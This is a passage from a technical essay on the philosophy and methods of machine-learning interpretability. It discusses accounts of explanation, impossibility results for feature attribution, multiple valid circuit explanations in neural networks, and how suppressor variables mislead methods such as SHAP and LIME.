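In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) take nearly the opposite view. They argue that four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science apply to neural networks as they would to any other phenomenon. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. It was trained on 41,479 images and agreed with expert radiologists on 77 percent of the test images.

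| Account | What an explanation does | Applied to the mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Deduces the event from particular facts and at least one law | The weights and architecture serve as laws, and the class follows from the pixel values |
| Inductive-statistical | Shows that a statistical law makes the event probable | Facts about the training make accurate outputs probable |
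| Causal-mechanical | Cites the causal processes and interactions that led to the event | The image passes through layers whose units exchange signals |
| New mechanist | Shows how parts and their activities regularly produce the phenomenon | The parts are units and layers, and their activity is signalling |

The deductive account of explanation dates from 1948, and statistical accounts came later. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) find in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* that AI independently made the same shift, from rule-based systems that could show their reasoning to methods such as LIME and SHAP.

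Erasmus and colleagues also defend what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it becomes, just as a deduction with a million premises is still a deduction. Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, but people can regain understanding by "interpretation," which means turning the explanation into one that is easier to understand. On this view, we already have an explanation of every output of every network.

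Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, rejects this for each account of explanation in turn. Carl Hempel's deductive account requires laws to be general and excludes statements that only summarize a finite number of particular facts. A list of one network's weights looks like such a summary, although the rule those weights define covers every possible image. A statistical law that the network is usually right doesn't explain why it gave this particular output. The network's units exchange numbers, not physical signals, so the causal vocabulary is only an analogy, a view Buijsman shares.

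Páez also makes a weaker objection, that nobody can verify which weights a network has because many settings would predict equally well. The training data indeed don't determine the weights, but the developer can open the file and read them.

Páez would rather give up the word "explanation" and aim for understanding, which shows in what a person can do. Someone who understands a model can say what it would do if things were different, and perhaps fix it or even game it. A student may know that carbon dioxide causes global warming, but doesn't understand the warming without some grasp of the greenhouse effect. Buijsman also cares about what would happen if things were different, but Páez requires a person who can work it out.

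Prasetya (2022) considers a fifth account of explanation, in which we explain many phenomena by bringing them under one pattern of argument. Prasetya argues that neural networks are not explainable in this sense. Buijsman is more hopeful about this account because it does not require explanations to cite causes.

### A derivation that explains nothing

Suppose the hospital takes the deductive account literally. It writes out every weight in the network and the pixel values of a mammogram, does millions of multiplications and additions, and arrives at the class "dense." The derivation is correct, but a radiologist who asked why the network assigned that class would learn almost nothing from it.

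Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, offers a way to say what is missing. Long multiplication proves that

$$7678 \times 3706 = 28{,}454{,}668,$$

and it's hard to imagine what more there could be to explain. It also proves that

$$12{,}345{,}679 \times 36 = 444{,}444{,}444,$$

but here we want to know why every digit is a 4. The reason is that 12,345,679 × 9 = 111,111,111, and 36 is 9 × 4. The same argument works for any digit $n$ from 1 to 9, so multiplying 12,345,679 by $9n$ gives a row of nine $n$'s.

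Dowek therefore defines an explanation as a proof that first establishes a general statement, without going through the cases one by one, and then applies it to the case at hand. Doing nine long multiplications would prove the same general statement but wouldn't explain it. The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its 1976 proof reduced the problem to checking 1,482 maps, and Dowek thinks this proof needs an explanation more than it provides one. Whether a proof explains its result is a matter of degree, since a proof with two cases can still do so.

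Dowek also requires the program to be small and fast, so that a person can trace its steps. Without this condition, running a network might seem to meet the definition, because its program applies to every image. Dowek raises the same problem with weather forecasts, where a program and sensor data together yield 19°C for Tokyo tomorrow. Dowek suggests one possible threshold, which is that the program and its input should together be shorter than the statement they explain.

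That threshold is too strict for single decisions. A yes-or-no loan decision carries one bit of information, and even "we refuse anyone with neither savings nor a guarantor" is longer. The threshold makes more sense for many decisions at once, because the bank's rule is much shorter than a table listing the decision for every possible set of answers on a long form. Research on compact proofs similarly treats a shorter derivation of a network's accuracy as a sign of better understanding.

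Erasmus and colleagues would reply that the long derivation is an explanation that nobody understands. This is partly a dispute about the word "explanation". But Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, gives two reasons to side with Dowek. First, explanations are for people, so a complete record of what led to an output doesn't explain it if nobody can understand the record. Second, an argument can have the form of a deductive explanation and still explain poorly. In a standard example, a magician casts a spell on some salt, and the salt dissolves in water. "All hexed salt dissolves in water" is true and the deduction is valid, but the salt would have dissolved without the spell.

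Abductive explanations handle the hexed salt problem well because they drop every feature that makes no difference. They also supply a general statement, which follows from the toy classifier's rule in a line or two. For a real network, a solver may establish the statement through a search that no person could follow. The applicant then knows that the statement holds for everyone like her but not why, as with the proof of the four colour theorem. Dowek accepts a clerk's appeal to the bank's rule as an explanation because the bank can adopt the rule like an axiom, but nobody adopted the rules that a network follows.

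### When nobody can do the derivation

For a large network, even a long derivation of the facts we want may be infeasible. The weights determine the network's output for every possible input, but no computer could try every input, and there may be no known shortcut. Researchers then have to study the network much as they study nature. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends using the coordinated discovery strategies of the life sciences to find out how a network's parts work together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include "causal-mechanistic" and "falsifiable" in their definition of mechanistic interpretability.

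Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, describe particle physicists who trained networks to tell signals from background events and wanted to know whether the networks had learned certain physical quantities without being given them. Adding those quantities to the data hardly improved performance, but removing all information about them ruined it. So the networks must have been using that information, although the experiments did not show how.

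Boge and Mosig want explanations that come out of such work to face the same tests as any scientific explanation. In 1797 the British navy began to give every sailor a daily ration of lemons against scurvy, yet for more than a century the remedy kept failing without anyone knowing why. "Citrus juice cures scurvy" fitted the early successes, but it implied that boiled juice and West Indian limes should work too. The vitamin C hypothesis explains both the successes and the failures, since boiled juice and those limes contained too little of the vitamin. A good test, then, is one where rival explanations predict different results. Boge and Mosig measure how well a hypothesis $H$ explains a result $E$ by

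$$\mathcal{E}(E,H) = \frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \neg E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \neg E)},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a network that detects tumours relies on dark spots in tissue images, and the spots are equally likely to be immune cells or an artefact of the dye. A laboratory repeats the images with another dye. The spots should reappear with a probability of 95 percent if they are cells and 5 percent if they are an artefact. If they do reappear, the probability that they are cells rises to 0.95, and otherwise it falls to 0.05, so the cell hypothesis scores 0.9 as an explanation of their reappearance.

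A derivation from the weights could not replace this experiment, because the question is about tissue. Boge and Mosig's demand applies mainly to explanations of this kind, which use a model to learn about the world. Buijsman can agree with them, because the claim here is about tumours rather than a function.

In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) asks for tests of claims about the model itself. Watson imagines a model that unexpectedly diagnoses a patient with a rare disease. If the model withdraws the diagnosis when the patient's doctor enters a lower heart rate and changes nothing else, then the heart rate was responsible for the diagnosis. Watson calls this a causal explanation and Buijsman would not, but both would check it by running the model on the same input.

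Watson mainly objects that popular methods such as LIME and SHAP come without error rates. Following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, Watson holds that passing a test is evidence for a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. If a proposed rule about a model holds for every input in a random sample, that is therefore evidence that the rule rarely fails, but not that it never fails. Such a test has an error rate even if the model is a deterministic mathematical object, because the researcher picks the inputs at random.

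Some errors are not due to chance. Watson points out that a local linear explanation can give a feature a positive, negative or zero weight, depending on how wide a neighbourhood it covers. For example, the best straight-line fit to $f(x) = x^3 - x$ has a slope of −0.4 between −1 and 1, but a slope of +1.4 between −2 and 2. Both slopes are exact, and more data would not bring them closer together. A user who sees only one slope, without the width of the neighbourhood, could easily draw the wrong conclusion about nearby inputs.

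### How far the argument reaches

Räz proposes to classify explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. These include the system in the world, the data, the function, the model that computes it, and the training procedure. The classification helps show where Buijsman's argument applies. The function and the model are mathematical objects, as is the training procedure once the data and random choices are recorded, but the borrowers or patients who supplied the data are not.

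If the premises hold, researchers don't need to find laws of nature or physical causes inside a network to explain it. A correct proof about the model also needs no support from tests, and a theorem like the one about approval rates can explain what no experiment on a single model could. But the argument gives no reason to expect that a short proof exists for any given network, or that anyone will find it. It also doesn't make experiments an inferior method, since someone who can't derive a fact about a function can still gather good evidence for it if the tests are severe.

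Räz is a pluralist about explanation. Philosophers have no agreed theory of scientific or mathematical explanation, so an explanation isn't good just because it fits one of their accounts. Räz still hopes for a limited set of reasonable questions about models, each with a limited set of acceptable answers. This view fits the cases here better than a single standard would. The rejected applicant needs a general statement short enough to use, while a regulator who asks how often a model fails may be satisfied with a rate from a severe test.

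Räz also points to a gap between the networks that mathematicians can analyse and the ones that people use. For some linear networks with one hidden layer, mathematicians have proved that training can't get stuck at a poor solution. Räz calls this a "how-possibly" explanation of why deep networks train so well, because it shows one way the success could come about. The theorem is certain for the networks it covers, but its application to deep nonlinear networks is a hypothesis until someone extends the proof or tests it.

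## Can observation and experiment single out one explanation?

An OR gate is on if at least one of its two inputs is on. When both are on, switching off either one alone changes nothing, so someone who tests them one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Yet each input alone guarantees that the gate is on, so each is a complete abductive explanation. SHAP gives the two inputs equal credit. If all four combinations of inputs are equally common, the gate is on 75 percent of the time. Fixing one input as on raises this to 100 percent, and then fixing the other adds nothing. SHAP averages each input's contribution over the two possible orders, so each scores 1/8.

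Philosophers call this overdetermination, because several causes are each sufficient for the outcome. More evidence wouldn't help, because we already know everything about the gate and "Which input turned it on?" still has two equally good answers.

Underspecification, by contrast, is a lack of evidence. Suppose the gate is somewhere inside a network, its inputs are two units that always switch on and off together, and a researcher wants to find out what it computes. She has five hypotheses, which predict these outputs:

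| The gate is on when | Both units on | First off | Second off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first unit is on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the second unit is on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| both units are on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| either unit is on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When she watches the network run, she sees both units on or both off, which rules out only "always." If she instead switches off one unit at a time while the other is on, she can't tell "either unit" from "always." Observation and experiment together leave only "either unit," the OR gate. But if she wants to name the one unit responsible, she still has two candidates. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, underspecification mainly affects methods that observe or predict, such as feature attribution and probes, while overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene.

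### Explanations of untrained networks

Some methods give much the same explanation for a trained network and one with random weights. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, are an early example. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps after each step. Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed as the network lost what it had learned. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, showed no change. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a classifier.

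Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of the training labels but were no more accurate than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and a casual viewer could easily have taken this for a sensible explanation of the network's output.

The outcome of such tests depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those for a random network, so the method can be useful. But when an image contains only one object, a map that highlights it is very weak evidence about the classifier.

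Sparse autoencoders can also find plausible features in random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model described what activated the feature, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a set of passages were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They did little better than chance in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

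Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something of interest in trained networks. In random networks, features tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers," which made them easy to describe. In the later layers of trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. The usual score doesn't reflect this difference because it measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity, not whether training produced the feature.

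### What feature scores leave open

A model that outputs 0.5, plus 0.25 for each input that is on, has the same SHAP scores as the OR gate when both inputs are on. Both models then output 1, against an average of 0.75, and each input scores 1/8. But switching off one input lowers this model's output to 0.75, while the OR gate still outputs 1. Nobody could predict from the scores which of these would happen.

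Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods has this problem when features are continuous. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input. Every method in it is complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores $\phi_j$ add up to the gap between the output and the average output over some reference distribution:

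$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)].$$

Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. The theorem also assumes that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can easily represent, and that the reference distribution includes some inputs outside the neighbourhood we are asking about.

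Suppose a model uses only income, on a scale where applicants are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and our applicant is at 0. With one feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(0) - E[f(X)]$. The models $f(x) = x$, $f(x) = -x$ and $f(x) = 0$ therefore all give income a score of 0. Yet more income would help her in the first, harm her in the second and make no difference in the third. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. Changing a model's outputs for very different applicants can shift $E[f(X)]$ enough to produce any score without affecting the model's behaviour near her.

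Now suppose someone has a rule for deciding from the score whether the output rises or falls with income. Let $a$ be the lowest probability, over all the rising models, that the rule gives the right answer, and let $b$ be the same for falling models. The theorem implies that

$$a + b \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" achieves 1 + 0. In this sense, these methods do no better than random guessing. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong half the time about the models people actually train.

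Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They then used explanation methods to judge whether increasing a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

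Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question exactly and then running the model on inputs that answer it. Suppose we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01, and we know that the output never changes faster than the feature does. If the output moves that far, it must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range. Each random trial then has at least a 20 percent chance of detecting a change, so twelve trials would miss it at most 7 percent of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they calculate that a 90 percent chance of detection takes roughly 20,000 runs.

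Rankings have a further problem when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that if equally good models rank correlated features differently, no single ranking method can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, one loan model may rely more on income, while an equally accurate one relies more on income tax paid. A ranking that is faithful to each model must either change between them or leave the two features unranked.

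### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

A network's internals provide far more evidence than its outputs, but even they may not be enough to single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough for an exhaustive search.

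They first tested every part of the network that might compute XOR by itself, and found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every unit that fitted its activations. They found about 536 such assignments per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from the algorithm, taking two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looking for places in the network where interchange interventions gave exactly the predicted results. Both algorithms had perfect alignments with the network, 159 in total.

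One reason for these numbers is that a unit's logical function can depend on which activations we count as "true." For example, a unit that computes $x_1 + x_2$ has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count everything above 0 as "true" and an AND gate if we count only 2, and both readings fit perfectly. Describing the unit as a counter would remove this ambiguity, but the search allowed only variables with two values.

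As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

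These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit with one superfluous unit counts as a separate explanation. But preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

### Alternative circuits in language models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, searched small groups of neurons in this way, which nobody can do for a whole language model. Each question took two steps, such as identifying the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and then naming its capital. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a prompt that asked only for the country. The model then usually preferred "France" to "Paris." Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

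Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. Across three models with one to two billion parameters, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change it. A researcher who reported one of these subsets as the neurons responsible would have left out another that also changed the answer. Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was higher), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between lower and higher confidence after seeing some of the results.

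In another of Yavuz's experiments, on a smaller model, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. The preference depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city, although the first result alone could suggest that they did.

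*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. How much this matters depends on whether the circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and finds that varying the inputs produces different circuits that are functionally interchangeable. Such differences are fairly harmless. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices in the analysis and finds circuits that are not interchangeable. A researcher's arbitrary choices could therefore affect her account of what the network does, as well as where in the network it happens.

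### When the alignment map does the work

Causal abstraction is stricter than ablation, but it relies on an alignment map to translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that researchers who allow any reversible map can match a network that solves a task to essentially any algorithm for that task.

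The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input from the activations and compute whatever value the algorithm gives its variable. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. Because the map itself can compute the algorithm, a perfect match reveals almost nothing about the network. The theorem does not apply to the hand-built adding network, whose location $A = x + y$ has the same value for the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), so no map can recover the original digits.

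Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice by training them. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and it has to name the recipient. With a powerful nonlinear map, the algorithm they tested perfectly matched untrained Pythia models of every size they tried. Among trained models, the match was worse for the two smallest, which never learned the task. On a simpler task, which asks whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched, accuracy on swaps exceeded 80 percent for small untrained networks. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the evidence about untrained networks is purely experimental.

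For one algorithm in the matching task, the maps stayed at about 50 percent, probably because they weren't powerful enough. In the sentence task, maps trained on one set of names failed on names they had not seen. A researcher can therefore expose some empty matches by testing a map on new kinds of input.

She can also allow only linear maps, such as rotations. For the largest language model in the study, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training. Sutter and colleagues consider this suggestive evidence for linear maps but admit that they can't formally justify preferring them. In 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. The restriction is therefore plausible for language models,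 but it is still an assumption, and any conclusion that relies on it depends on that assumption being true.

### Ways to narrow the choice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends addressing underspecification by restricting the class of explanations. This works well against maps that could fit anything, but a class that is too narrow may exclude the right answer, as when the search for logic gates left out "counter".

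The recommended remedy for overdetermination is a richer set of interventions. With the OR gate, switching off both units at once shows that they matter. In a large network, it is hard to know which units to switch off together, because 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

Comparing a trained network with random ones would have caught the unresponsive saliency maps and the uninformative scores for autoencoders. A researcher can also compare the network with a partly trained version of itself, to find out when a feature appeared. But rival explanations may all pass such tests.

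If several explanations remain, she can report all of them, as Asiaee advises, though most papers about circuits present only one. Reporting them all would show readers how much depends on details such as the choice of examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and offers guarantees of stability against such changes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) avoids choosing among explanations by testing whether two models share an interpretation without first deciding what it is.

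Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. An explanation that lets a developer predict and control a network may be good enough even if it has rivals. This is reasonable, but missing an alternative can do the most damage when the goal is control. If a developer tries to remove a dangerous behaviour by disabling only one of two pathways, each sufficient to produce it, the behaviour will remain.

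### Do formal methods escape?

Formal methods also produce many explanations. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever at least 6 of 11 features are present, and all 11 are. Any six of them form an abductive explanation, so there are 462. Gross and colleagues likewise proved many lower bounds on the accuracy of the same networks. But all 462 explanations are true at once, and so are all the bounds, since a network that is right at least 95 percent of the time is also right at least 70 percent of the time.

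The proved statements avoid this conflict because none is presented as a description of the only mechanism. Experimental claims can be limited in the same way. For example, "this algorithm matches the network under this alignment" is true of both XOR algorithms. The algorithms become competing explanations when someone adds that the network really uses one of them, and neither an abductive explanation nor an accuracy bound addresses which one it uses.

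A true explanation can mislead someone who doesn't know about the other explanations. Suppose a bank refuses everyone under 25 and everyone who earns less than $20,000. A 23-year-old who earns $15,000 asks why it refused her. "You earn less than $20,000" is a complete abductive explanation. But if she finds a better-paid job and reapplies at 24, the bank will refuse her again. Her case is an OR gate with refusal as the output. The only contrastive explanation includes both age and income, so she would have learned from it that both had to change.

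### Settling the question for one task

Whether evidence can single out one explanation depends on which questions a researcher asks about the network, which explanations she considers, and how she measures error. To prove that an explanation is unique, she has to show that it answers every question correctly and that every other candidate gets at least one wrong. A single rival that does equally well is enough to disprove uniqueness.

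With a large language model, a researcher usually can't list all the rival explanations. Searching for a rival and finding none is evidence that her explanation is unique only to the extent that the search would probably have found a rival if there were one. She could test the search on a network into which she has built two pathways, each sufficient to produce the behavior.

If she finds a rival, she can look for an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, and carry it out. Sometimes there may be no such intervention, because the explanations predict the same result for every possible experiment on the network. A developer who wants to predict or change the network's behaviour could then use either.

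## Can a model be explained without knowing how its data arose?

A diagnostic model can rely on a patient's age even when the disease is equally common at every age. Haufe and colleagues describe such a case, in which the disease is associated with high blood pressure. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so whether a reading is unusual depends on how old the patient is. Including age therefore improves the prediction, although age alone does not predict the disease. A doctor who learns only that the model relies on age will probably assume, wrongly, that the disease is more common at some ages than at others.

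Age is a suppressor variable here, meaning that it is independent of the target (the outcome the model predicts) but helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

### Two suppressors in numbers

In the first example that Haufe and colleagues use, the target $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model sees two features:

$$x_1 = y + h_1, \qquad x_2 = h_2.$$

The noise terms $h_1$ and $h_2$ are Gaussian with mean 0. Let their variances be 0.8 and 0.5, and their correlation 0.8. The second feature is pure noise, so it says nothing about $y$ by itself. But it is a good clue to the noise in the first feature, because the best guess of $h_1$ from $h_2$ is

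$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{0.8}{0.5}}\;h_2 \approx 1.01\,h_2.$$

The best classifier subtracts this guess from $x_1$ and checks whether the result is positive. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, it computes

$$f(x) = 0.70\,x_1 - 0.71\,x_2.$$

The suppressor has a slightly larger weight than $x_1$, and with other variances its weight can be more than twice as large. This weight is justified because adding the suppressor raises the best classifier's accuracy from 86.8 percent with $x_1$ alone to 96.9 percent.

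The second example has no noise. The first feature is $x_1 = y - x_2$, where the suppressor $x_2$ is again independent of $y$. The model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ recovers $y$ exactly. It gives the suppressor a weight of 1, yet its output is independent of the suppressor because the output always equals $y$.

### What explanation methods report

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular methods do in the first example. Here are the results for the input (2, 1), where $f$ is 0.69:

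| Method | First feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from (0, 0) | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, marginal version | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, conditional version | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Change needed to reach the nearest counterfactual | −0.49 | +0.49 |
| Pattern (covariance with the output) | 0.91 | 0 |

LIME's scores are roughly proportional to the gradient, so it credits the suppressor as well. (The formulas that Wilming and colleagues print for Integrated Gradients and for counterfactuals contain slips, but the corrected values in the table support the same conclusion.)

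The conditional SHAP score gives the suppressor credit because the suppressor becomes informative once we know the first feature. Alone, it does not help predict the output, so fixing it before the first feature leaves the expected output at 0. But if we fix the first feature at 2, then fixing the suppressor at 1 lowers the expected output from 0.95 to 0.69.

In the second example, the suppressor can even get most of the credit. Suppose $x_2$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and someone with $y = 1$ has $x_2 = 3$ and therefore $x_1 = -2$. Marginal SHAP gives −2 to the informative feature and +3 to the suppressor. Conditional SHAP gives them 0.27 and 0.73.

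Developers often check an explanation by removing the features it ranks highly and seeing whether the model gets worse. These tests also make the suppressor look important. Removing it lowers accuracy in the first example from 96.9 to 86.8 percent. Shuffling its values among people instead lowers accuracy to about 81 percent, because the model then subtracts someone else's noise. The test correctly shows that the model needs this feature, but not whether the feature predicts the target or only removes noise from another feature.

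Pattern, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, gives the suppressor a score of exactly 0. It uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, so it needs data as well as the model. Wilming and colleagues found a few other methods that pass, and all of them use the correlations in the data.

### Benchmarks with known answers

With real data, researchers rarely know which features are related to the target. Wilming, Budding and colleagues therefore generated 100 data sets for *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class of an image affected patches in the upper left and lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the patches in the upper left and upper right. The pixels in the upper-right patch are suppressors because a good classifier can use them to remove the distractor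 from the upper left.

They trained linear classifiers on these images and scored each explanation method by its AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random class-related pixel above a random unrelated one. Guessing scores 0.5. Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, LIME and two methods based on shuffling features levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, and Pattern came close to 1.

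Pattern's success is unsurprising because the benchmark defines an important pixel as one related to the class, and Pattern was built to measure that relation in linear models. LIME's low score shows that it is a poor guide to which pixels carry information about the class, but it may still have described the classifier accurately.

A newer experiment is harder to excuse in this way. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs had a watermark. In the second, half of each had one, and the third version had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 when the watermark was still more common on dogs, but only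 0.79 when it was equally common on both. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both tests.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark. The presence of a watermark accounted for more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance the methods gave to that area, while the role of the watermark in training accounted for at most 3 percent. Even for networks trained without watermarks, the methods produced maps that highlighted the watermark, much as an edge detector would.

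In 2019, researchers took a highlighted watermark as a sign that a classifier of horses and cars had learned to rely on it. They may have been right about that classifier, but these results suggest that the map would have looked similar if they had been wrong. An unfamiliar watermark may still disturb a network's output and so deserve some importance, but an engineer couldn't use the maps to find out which network had learned the shortcut.

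### One function, two sets of data

Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a model unambiguously without knowing the correlation or causal structure of its data. They apply this conclusion even to linear models and others usually considered simple enough to read.

In the second example, the function $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ uses $x_2$ only to cancel noise. Suppose instead that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are someone's earnings from two unrelated jobs, and $y$ is her total earnings. The same function again predicts $y$ exactly, but $x_2$ is now part of $y$. A method that uses only the function and the input has to give $x_2$ the same score in both cases, so the score can't show which role $x_2$ plays.

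Haufe and colleagues propose the statistical association property as a minimum requirement. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target. This rules out credit for suppressors, but it can also exclude features that determine the target only in combination. For example, if the target is the product of two fair coin tosses, scored 1 for heads and −1 for tails, neither toss alone is associated with the target, though the two together determine it. No method that meets the requirement could mark either toss as important.

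Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use an example of this kind to argue that looking at features one at a time is not enough. (They appear to code the coins as 0 and 1, for which the example fails.) But looking at features together is what lets suppressors in. Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Her glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

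where $C$ is the carbohydrate in her breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 if she has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this population, 15 percent of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat for breakfast. Suppose her reading is 135. If she ate 60 grams of carbohydrate, the probability that she has diabetes is 66 percent. If she ate 100 grams, it is 0.3 percent, because the breakfast already accounts for the high reading. Shapley values computed from such data therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader might take it for a health benefit.

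To fix this, Martin and Haufe treat the other features as set by an intervention instead of observed. If someone sets the glucose value by hand, it no longer reflects the breakfast or the disease, so knowing about the breakfast no longer helps predict the disease, and the breakfast's score is 0. The glucose reading still gets credit for what it reveals once we know about the breakfast. In a simulated example with more variables, ordinary Shapley values gave a high body mass index a negative score for diabetes, although people with a high index were more likely to have diabetes. The causal version gave the high index a positive score.

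However, the method requires knowing which variables cause which, and observational data are usually not enough to determine that. It also requires fitting two models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features. Its scores describe how the features relate to diabetes, so they would be the same whichever model a hospital had trained.

### Does the model use the suppressor?

One could object that the methods in the table are not wrong, because the classifier does subtract the second feature. As a description of the function, a score of −0.71 is right and Pattern's 0 is misleading. The methods' scores are wrong only if we take them to describe the world.

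The critics concede much of this. In their benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence a model from features related to its target, and they put the suppressor in the first group. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses. But they doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning when the output is independent of that feature.

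Intervening on a feature has at least two meanings. In the blood pressure model, the output changes if a nurse types 70 instead of 50 for the patient's age. If the patient really were 70, her normal blood pressure would also be different, and the two changes would roughly cancel in the output. Haufe and colleagues write that interventions on $x_2$ in their second example would not affect the output. That is true if $x_2$ changes in the world, because $x_1$ then changes too, but not if someone changes only the value of $x_2$ entered into the model.

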